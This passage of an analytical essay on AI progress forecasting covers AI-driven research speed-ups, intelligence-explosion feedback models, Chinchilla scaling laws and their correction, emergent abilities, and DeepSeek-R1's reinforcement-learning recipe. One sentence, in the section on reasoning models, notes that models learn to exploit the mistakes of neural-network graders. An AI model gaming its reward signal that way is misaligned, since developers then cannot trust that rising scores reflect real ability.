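If compute stays the same, tripling research effort takes nine times as much labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up in methods requires four to nine times as much. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up in labour may be about tenfold after several months. This would be like every researcher at Anthropic doing ten days' work each day.

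Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. But an earlier staff figure, the fourfold gain that Anthropic reported from Mythos, was controversial. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that the figure should mean Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff lost all AI help but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author thought a gain that large very unlikely.

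Cotra's calculation assumes that METR is right to attribute the faster pace of progress to AI. If reinforcement learning instead made progress easier, as nostalgebraist suggests, the pace could have doubled even if Anthropic's researchers were working much less than ten times faster.

### The AI Futures Project's uplift model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses such speed-ups to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group used to forecast its arrival from METR's time horizons. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore prefer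 to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks uplift minus 1, which is the extra work that AI makes possible. It assumes that this quantity keeps doubling at a constant rate. If U is the present uplift, d is the doubling time in months, and V is the uplift at which coding is fully automated, the wait is

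months = d × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that full automation would come at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. That puts full automation in May 2028.

The doubling time rests mainly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The estimated doubling time was lengthened to about three and a half months because Mythos was ahead of the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo went up to five partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but the doubling time stays the same if they always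 exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor.

Changing one of Kokotajlo's numbers at a time gives these dates:

| Assumption changed | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Full automation at an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

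The uplift of 4 is the staff's own estimate, and 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, based on a METR study that probably underestimated the benefit. The threshold of 32 is the median in the group's more complicated model. Raising the threshold by more than half adds less than four months, so the threshold, which is the hardest number to guess, affects the wait least. The doubling time matters much more, since the wait is proportional to it.

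The calculation ends with automated coding, however, and a company also needs somebody to decide what to code.

#### The November revision

METR's report led the group to revise its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the report to estimate that AI is now making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

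The revision is mainly about a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. Now all the authors expect it in 2027, assuming no large deliberate slowdown. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

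They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's data on how much of its research is led by AI gives late 2027, and doing the same with the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. The runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure give a median of February 2027, or later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

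The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on data from the same company, mostly from the same year. If Anthropic had a one-time jump, it would look like a trend in most of them. Filtering a model using an observation that was very unlikely under that model is also risky. The model may be wrong, as the search for its faults assumes, but the observation may be wrong instead, since METR's own range reaches down to 1.3.

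### A loop in three stages

An intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until AI is superintelligent, requires more than an AI that does research quickly. Each round of AI self-improvement must lead to a bigger or quicker one, even if the company gets no more compute. Davidson divides this loop into three stages: more capable models do more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort (which also depends on compute), and more effort produces more capable models.

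As a simplified model of the loop, suppose that a small improvement in AI models leads to a further improvement r times as large, which leads to another in the same way. If r is more than 1, each improvement is larger than the last. If r is less than 1, the improvements shrink, and together they add up to 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) times the first. A loop with an r of 0.5 would therefore double the progress that comes from outside it, such as from new chips and new staff, without causing runaway growth.

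Davidson thinks METR's report changes the estimate most at the first stage. Anthropic's models gained about as many points on the index as two years of progress at the old pace would have added, and this apparently produced far more additional labour than Davidson would have expected.

The second stage changes little. Progress doubled although training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra labour barely helps unless compute accelerates too. Davidson finds a milder view more plausible, that compute will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and the doubling doesn't test that. Davidson first wrote, on 12 November, that the report ruled out strong bottleneck views held by some economists, but six days later revised this to say only that it counts against the most extreme one.

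At the third stage, Davidson makes a small upward revision, because non-AI factors probably made progress easier in late 2025. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should revise this stage more, since they need another reason why the same effort now produces more. That applies to nostalgebraist's explanation, but if reinforcement learning brought a single jump, the next round of research won't necessarily be as productive.

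Davidson considers accelerating progress more likely than before but is still unsure whether it will happen, and is less confident than the AI Futures Project. Even without a runaway loop, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But Naam calculates that this feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself, partly because returns diminish sharply and AI companies already need exponentially growing resources just to maintain their pace. Each generation of models may do more research, but the next is also harder to build.

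If Naam's measure of strength works like r, his estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak puts r between 0.1 and 0.2. AI would then be speeding up progress by only 11% to 25%. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 implies an r of about 0.4. This comparison is rough because it assumes that the loop has had time to settle, but it suggests that METR's result and Naam's estimate can't both be right. It also suggests that METR could be right about the present speed-up and Naam could be right that there is no runaway loop, since 0.4 is well below 1.

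Naam's case, written in September before METR's report, rested partly on the absence of any signs of runaway acceleration. METR has since found acceleration at one company, but a doubling is far from runaway. Naam allowed for being wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that the debate needs better data.

The value of r may also be rising. AI did very little of Anthropic's research at the start of 2026, so a loop that is too weak today could become strong enough once models do more of the work. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Naam's diminishing returns would counteract this acceleration, and there is less than a year of data for comparing the two.

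### Compute or research taste

People who doubt the loop often point to experiments. An AI system may have a thousand ideas before lunch, but the company still has to train models to find out which ones work. How much this matters depends on how well extra labour can make up for scarce compute. Cotra's square-root formula assumes that it can always do so to some degree. Economists also use formulas in which the scarcer input sets a limit. With compute fixed and the two inputs equally important, three versions of the formula give these results:

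| How well labour replaces compute | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly well (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 times | No limit |
| Less well | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| Poorly | 1.8 times | 2 times |

The figures are only illustrative, but they show why today's data can't settle the argument. In every row, ten times as much labour makes progress two or three times faster, and the predictions diverge only later, when AI supplies a hundred or a thousand times as much labour. METR's finding of no obvious bottlenecks covers the next 12 months, which may be too short to reach that point. METR is also confident that growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, but Davidson notes that the picture would change if compute for experiments had also grown faster.

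Davidson also raises the problem that some methods may work only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the past decade's gains to the transformer and other changes whose benefits grow with compute. If future gains also depend on scale, AI systems doing research with a fixed stock of chips could run small experiments very quickly and still miss the most important methods.

The usual answer is research taste, or skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. A researcher who needs ten experiments to find a good method uses a tenth of the compute of one who needs a hundred, so better taste can partly replace chips. Lifland and colleagues assume that the best human researchers' taste is worth about four times that of a median researcher. If AI could match and then surpass the best researchers, a shortage of compute would hold it back much less.

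The evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. Lifland and colleagues cite preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, though on tasks with verifiable answers. Owen (2026) reports Epoch AI's first results from a test called InnovationEval in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* and answers the title's question with a plain "No". If AI's taste stays mediocre, companies could automate nearly all their coding and still have a few senior people deciding how to use their chips.

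The disagreement over taste also determines whether this view holds up if essential ideas are missing, as some critics think. AECI measures performance on well-specified tasks, and a laboratory can raise its models' scores faster by finding ordinary compute multipliers faster. Benson-Tilsen argued that making routine work ten times faster wouldn't produce ten times as many important ideas. Anthropic's doubled pace is compatible with that argument. The evidence against it would be much stronger if an AI system proposed a way for models to learn on the job, chose the experiments to test it, and turned out to be right.

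## What scaling laws do and do not predict

A developer planning to spend ten times more on its next model wants to know what it will get for the money. People who think existing methods are enough usually expect new abilities that they can roughly predict. Their critics think only the error rate is predictable. Both sides cite scaling laws, so it helps to look at what these formulas contain.

### The formula and its constants

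The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They worked at DeepMind and wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the formula that Ho and colleagues later used to measure algorithmic progress:

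L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N and D are again the number of weights and the amount of training text, here counted in tokens. Even an ideal predictor would have a loss of E, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next token. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

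They used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Multiplying both the weights and the tokens by ten takes about 100 times the compute and gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The loss is a logarithm, so it can be converted into a probability. The model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about one in seven at a loss of 1.94, and about one in six at 1.81.

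The formula worked for Hoffmann and colleagues. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and was trained on about five times as much text. It used about as much compute as Gopher and beat it on a large range of tests.

### The correction

Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a chart in the original paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their own fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

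They found two mistakes in the original. The fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, which one of Hoffmann's lead co-authors confirmed. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The paper's error margins had been a clue that something was wrong, because margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

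With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.97 instead of 1.94, and the predicted loss for the model with 100 times the compute is 1.89 instead of 1.81. The two versions differ more on how much further the loss can fall. The larger model is still 0.12 above the lowest possible loss in the original version, but 0.07 above it in the corrected one. The corrected constants also imply about 30% less improvement from the hundredfold increase in compute.

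The recommended ratio of training tokens to weights proved more reliable than the fitted constants. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per weight, as their two other methods suggested. Their published formula implied about 70, but the corrected formula is consistent with 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio stays nearly constant as compute grows because α and β are almost equal, which makes both terms shrink at almost the same rate.

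A formula that fits existing models well can still predict larger ones poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula fits the original data well when fitted to all of it. When the formula is fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones get worse as the gap in compute widens. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling, found that the choice of equation, training setup and fitting method can also change a study's conclusions. Most of the papers left out details needed to reproduce their fits.

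### From a lower loss to a new ability

The formula predicts L, an average over every token in a text, rather than ability in mathematics, programming or planning. Most tokens are routine, and Gwern's pronoun example showed that a mistake no human reader would make can add almost nothing to the average. A fall from 1.94 to 1.81 could therefore come from slightly better guesses everywhere, or from much better guesses at the few tokens a proof depends on.

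The loss also depends on which text researchers use to measure it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. At the same loss on web text, the RedPajama models did better on a test of answering questions in conversation, but at the same loss on programming code, the C4 models did better. Someone using loss to choose between the collections could therefore have picked either one.

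#### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The most famous successful forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's programming ability, using a set of Python problems called HumanEval. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It recorded the predictions before training finished and divided the problems into six groups by difficulty. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions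 for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

This was a real forecast of an ability from training compute, over a very large range. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because it needed problems that the smaller models could solve at least occasionally. Researchers can measure and extrapolate improvement from a small model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, but not from one that never succeeds. The method therefore works best for abilities that models already have in a weak form, whereas the debate about AGI is largely about abilities that current models may lack altogether.

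OpenAI published no comparable forecast for the bar exam, where GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor around the bottom 10%. It also wrote that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". On one task, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

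The year before, Wei, Tay and colleagues had argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities can't be predicted from smaller models. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and then did much better. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but only at 68 billion. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, Wei and colleagues identified 137 such abilities.

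Scale has brought progress on at least one problem that experts suspected needed a different method. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design and suggested training one that could read text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored well above chance while still reading in one direction, using about eight times as much training compute. GPT-3's developers couldn't have predicted this from its scores, which hadn't improved as the models grew.

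A method can fail in small models and still help in large ones. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its steps helped only once models reached around 100 billion weights, and that training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion weights or fewer. A laboratory that tested either method only on small models would have rejected it.

#### The reply that scoring creates the jump

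In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If p is the chance of getting each digit right, and the digits are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is p^5:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
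|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

If a test counts a five-digit answer as correct only when every digit is right, and errors on each digit are independent, a model that improves from 50% to 70% accuracy per digit raises its score from 3% to 17%. Improving from 70% to 90% raises the score to 59%. On a chart of scores, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model has been improving steadily.

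Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the jump became a smooth curve. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores, an exact match with the right answer or a correct choice from a list. They produced "emergent" abilities in image networks too, by choosing a strict enough score.

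Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the models' loss on the right answers improved before their scores rose. But they noted that this didn't let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) presents evidence against the scoring explanation. It reports how models performed at different points in training on two broad exams, one in English and one in Chinese, using smooth measures as well as the usual score. On every measure, performance stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain point, and then improved.

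Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is convincing for arithmetic, but it doesn't seem to cover every case. It also helps forecasters less than the word "mirage" suggests. Users often need the whole answer to be right, because a program with one wrong line may not run, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying improvement is smooth. A forecaster can predict the jump only by finding the quantity that improves smoothly and measuring it in small models. OpenAI did this by giving small models many attempts at each programming problem.

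#### The trouble with multiple choice

For multiple-choice tests, even a good underlying measure may not be enough to predict scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how a score is calculated, using five families of models and twelve tests. The model first assigns the right answer a probability out of everything it could write. The scorer then compares the probabilities of only the listed answers and gives a point if the right one is highest.

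To predict a model's score on a multiple-choice test, a forecaster has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, as well as that of the right answer. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%. It gets the point because the right answer has the higher probability. A larger model that gives the right answer 4% and the wrong one 5% loses the point, although it is twice as likely to produce the right answer.

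"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" measured how closely the result on each question in ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, followed compute. For the probability of the right answer alone, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. When the right answer was compared with the listed wrong ones, only about 40% did, and the final scoring lowered this share further. Switching to the Brier score, a smooth measure based on squared errors in the probabilities, didn't help. The 2023 paper "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had used the Brier score to make jumps in performance disappear, so a measure that gives a smooth curve doesn't necessarily make results predictable.

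### How well benchmark forecasts work now

Scores on individual tests often don't follow a simple trend. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

A trend that holds in one laboratory may also fail in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two projects had both used. On a test of common sense, models' scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other. The projects had given the models different numbers of possible answers. These results come from only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues say better techniques may overcome the difficulties. They note that neural networks were also once notoriously hard to train.

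Averages are easier to predict than single test scores because some of the errors cancel out, as the project that Lourie and colleagues re-examined had also noted. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) gives a recent example. It predicts the loss on the answers to each of 17 tasks from compute, converts each loss into a score, and combines the scores. For a larger model left out of the fit, the predicted combined score was 0.3837 and the actual one was 0.3865. This is very close, but the larger model used only about a five-hundredth of Chinchilla's compute.

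More flexible methods can also reduce the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on how other models improved. It forecasts a model's scores from the model's earlier scores and losses on individual tokens, without assuming a particular curve. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped formula. It also worked on kinds of models that weren't in its training data.

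*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to forecast abilities that small models barely have. It gives models hints on benchmark questions, measures how scores change with model size and the amount of help, and uses the pattern to predict how larger models would do without hints. This could help with the hard problems that OpenAI had to leave out in 2023, but it doesn't yet give an informative forecast for every model family on every benchmark.

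#### The best score a budget can buy

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how good a model pretrained with a given amount of compute can get after post-training, which is closer to what a company wants to know. It uses results from about 7,000 models on six tests to estimate, for each level of compute, a limit that 98% of models would not exceed. It fits these limits to models from one period, usually three months, and checks them against models from the next.

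On four of the six tests, which cover knowledge and reasoning, the share of newer models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Even a limit set far too high would meet that standard, since 100% of models would fall below it. But Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that penalises overly loose limits, and it stayed stable on the same four tests.

On the hardest MATH problems, by contrast, newer models kept exceeding the limit, even though they had used no more pretraining compute. Forecasts of maths scores based on pretraining compute alone would have been too low, presumably because developers were getting better at post-training. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training recipe could raise the limits on other tests in the same way. They also tested only within the range of compute that earlier models had covered, so we can't infer from the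 stable results how a model larger than any before it would perform.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning than they did two years ago, and Hoffmann's formula doesn't cover it. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried to find an equivalent formula for it. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour).

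They used an S-shaped curve because a pass rate can't go above 100%:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the model's pass rate after an amount C of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is its pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, the model has made 80% of its possible gain at twice M and 94% at four times M.

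Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion weights, and extended it to 100,000. The real run followed the prediction closely. So did a run on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, where they extended the curve from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Their scaling law for reinforcement learning came out four months before Patel said, in February 2026, that nobody had published one. But it applies to particular recipes on moderately sized models, so outsiders can't use it to check what Anthropic or OpenAI can predict about their own models.

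These forecasts cover a two- to threefold increase in compute, compared with a thousandfold or more for OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts. They predict performance on 1,000 maths questions that the researchers set aside from the collection they used for training. Scores on a separate maths contest also rose, but Khatri and colleagues say they didn't fully study how well the gains carry over to different questions.

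The ceiling depends on the recipe. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the last step of the model's calculation raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of a single recipe differ by only about 0.02. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked better at first levelled off lower than the alternatives.

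Both sides of the debate can use this result. Once a laboratory has a stable recipe, it can run part of the training, extrapolate the curve, and decide whether to pay for the rest, which is close to settled engineering. But if the curve's ceiling is too low, more compute won't help, and someone has to find a better recipe or start from a larger model. Khatri and colleagues built their recipe by combining and testing methods that mostly existed already, which suggests that at least some of these improvements don't need a major new idea.

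### How far ahead spending can forecast

Compute for frontier training has been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, the range of each kind of forecast converts into years:

| What researchers predicted | Increase in compute | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | 10,000 times | 8 |
| GPT-4's pass rate on most HumanEval problems | 1,000 times | 6 |
| Pass rates in a 2025 test of scaling laws | up to about 100 times | 4 |
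| Pass rates in reinforcement learning, with an unchanged recipe | 2 to 3 times | 0.6 to 0.9 |

The third row comes from *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), which tested forecasts of how often models would solve problems on one benchmark. The forecasts were useful when they included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target model's compute, but unreliable otherwise. OpenAI's forecasts for HumanEval did better, but OpenAI had chosen problems that suited the method.

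Even four years overstates how far ahead a scaling law can forecast, because the law holds only while developers keep using similar methods. Over the past four years they have added reasoning and large-scale reinforcement learning, and made pretraining more efficient. A formula fitted before these changes would now overestimate the compute needed to reach a given loss and miss most of the gains from post-training. The range for reinforcement learning is probably also shorter than the table suggests. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, its first reasoning model, so a forecast covering a threefold increase in compute would not have reached from o1 to o3.

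Within those limits, a developer can forecast pretraining loss well, and often the average of many benchmark scores or the pass rate on problems that smaller models sometimes solve. Forecasts for a single benchmark are less dependable, and developers need to check them against a larger model before relying on them. Nobody has shown that developers can use spending to predict when a model will first do something that no smaller model does even occasionally, or the best performance an untested recipe can reach.

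A forecast of AGI must also link a loss or benchmark score to the ability to do most intellectual work. Sarma and colleagues list scaling laws among the inputs that carry a "genuine predictive signal", but they also say the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate its AGI predictions against. Someone who accepts all the curves in this debate can still put AGI at almost any point along them.

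## Reasoning models: a new method or more of the same?

In late 2024 OpenAI began training models to reason at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed. This was the biggest change in training since the first chatbots, and every side of the debate can cite it as support. Supporters of existing methods say the same networks are being trained in a different way. Critics take the change as proof that larger networks were no longer enough. People who extrapolate trends see a new idea that arrived just as the old one was yielding less.

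### From larger models to longer reasoning

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Days later, Reuters quoted Sutskever as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

Scores from Epoch AI suggest that pretraining still worked but had become less rewarding. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about two points above the trend for models without reasoning, but OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had scored 142.7 two months earlier. A year later, Sutskever told Patel that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining, though he was going by what people said on Twitter.

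OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. It reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths exam for American high-school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. The company said it used reinforcement learning but gave few details. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and explained how it had trained the model.

### How the training works

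Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe two models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek's pretrained base model and learned only by reinforcement, without seeing any worked solutions. The training repeated these steps:

1. The model received a question with a checkable answer and wrote 16 separate attempts, each with its reasoning first and its answer at the end.
2. A program checked each attempt. For maths it compared the final answer with the known one, and for code it ran a set of tests. Correct attempts earned a reward, and the model earned another for laying out its response properly.
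3. The program compared each attempt's reward, r, with those of the other attempts at the same question, using A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training adjusted the weights to make attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Limits on the size of each change helped keep the process stable.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the reward for layout. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. The base model must therefore sometimes succeed before this method can improve it.

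DeepSeek made 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 200,000 questions. R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Its responses grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. Part of the improvement came from the researchers' decision to double the maximum response length after 8,200 updates, after which both scores and response lengths jumped.

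R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on more examples. The later stages also used ratings from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
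| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers to general requests) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The additional stages barely changed the AIME score and lowered the science score. They mainly helped with programming contests and with giving answers that users like.

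DeepSeek also had a good idea of which problems the same method would solve next. R1 couldn't use a search engine or calculator, but Guo and colleagues expected the next version to fix this because training tasks for tool use are easy to build. R1 had improved little over DeepSeek's previous model at software engineering, which they blamed on how long the tests take to run. But they called tasks that can't be checked reliably, such as writing, an open challenge. So once the method worked, at least some of the remaining work looked like engineering to the people doing it.

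### Was it foreseeable?

Most of the techniques had been public for years. In 2021, Cobbe and other OpenAI researchers had a model write many solutions to each maths word problem and trained a second model to pick out the correct ones. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, in which a model attempts questions, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats. This is close to DeepSeek's loop, though STaR used a much smaller model and easier questions. Google DeepMind researchers published a related method, ReST, in 2023. In early 2024, a DeepSeek paper on maths models introduced the company's method of comparing attempts within a group.

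About two and a half years passed between STaR and o1, but only four months between the preview of o1 and R1. DeepSeek evidently saved a lot of time because it knew the approach worked and had a strong base model ready.

Nobody could tell from the public ingredients which version of the idea to scale up. One option was to train a second network, called a value function, to judge how well an unfinished attempt is going. The model could then get feedback on a wrong turn before finishing the attempt. DeepSeek did without a value function, partly because such a network is usually about as large as the model and has to predict the final result from a partial answer. It also avoided using neural networks to grade reasoning, because models learn to exploit the graders' mistakes. The simplest reward, based on whether the final answer was right, turned out to be enough.

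Researchers still disagreed about value functions after R1. When Patel mentioned DeepSeek's doubts about them, Sutskever said the doubts showed a "lack of faith in deep learning" and that he fully expected developers to use value functions. He thinks they would make training more efficient, but that developers could get the same results more slowly without them.

The method may also not have worked until base models improved. Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek's base model had been trained on so much maths and code that it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. A laboratory that tried the same loop in 2022 might have had too few correct attempts for its model to learn from.

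A few forecasters got the direction right, including Gwern in 2020 and Aschenbrenner three months before o1, but neither said when reinforcement learning would produce these gains or how large they would be. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued since 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, wrote in November 2024 that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. He had good reason to think so about pretraining, but the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 18 points over the next 13 months.

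Even people who knew about o1 underestimated the results of its successor, o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. The forecaster Peter Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that the results were well beyond what people had anticipated. He adds that the model itself was slow to arrive and underwhelming by comparison.

### Did the training add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025) that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The usual score is pass@1, which allows one attempt. A large k shows which problems the model can solve at all.

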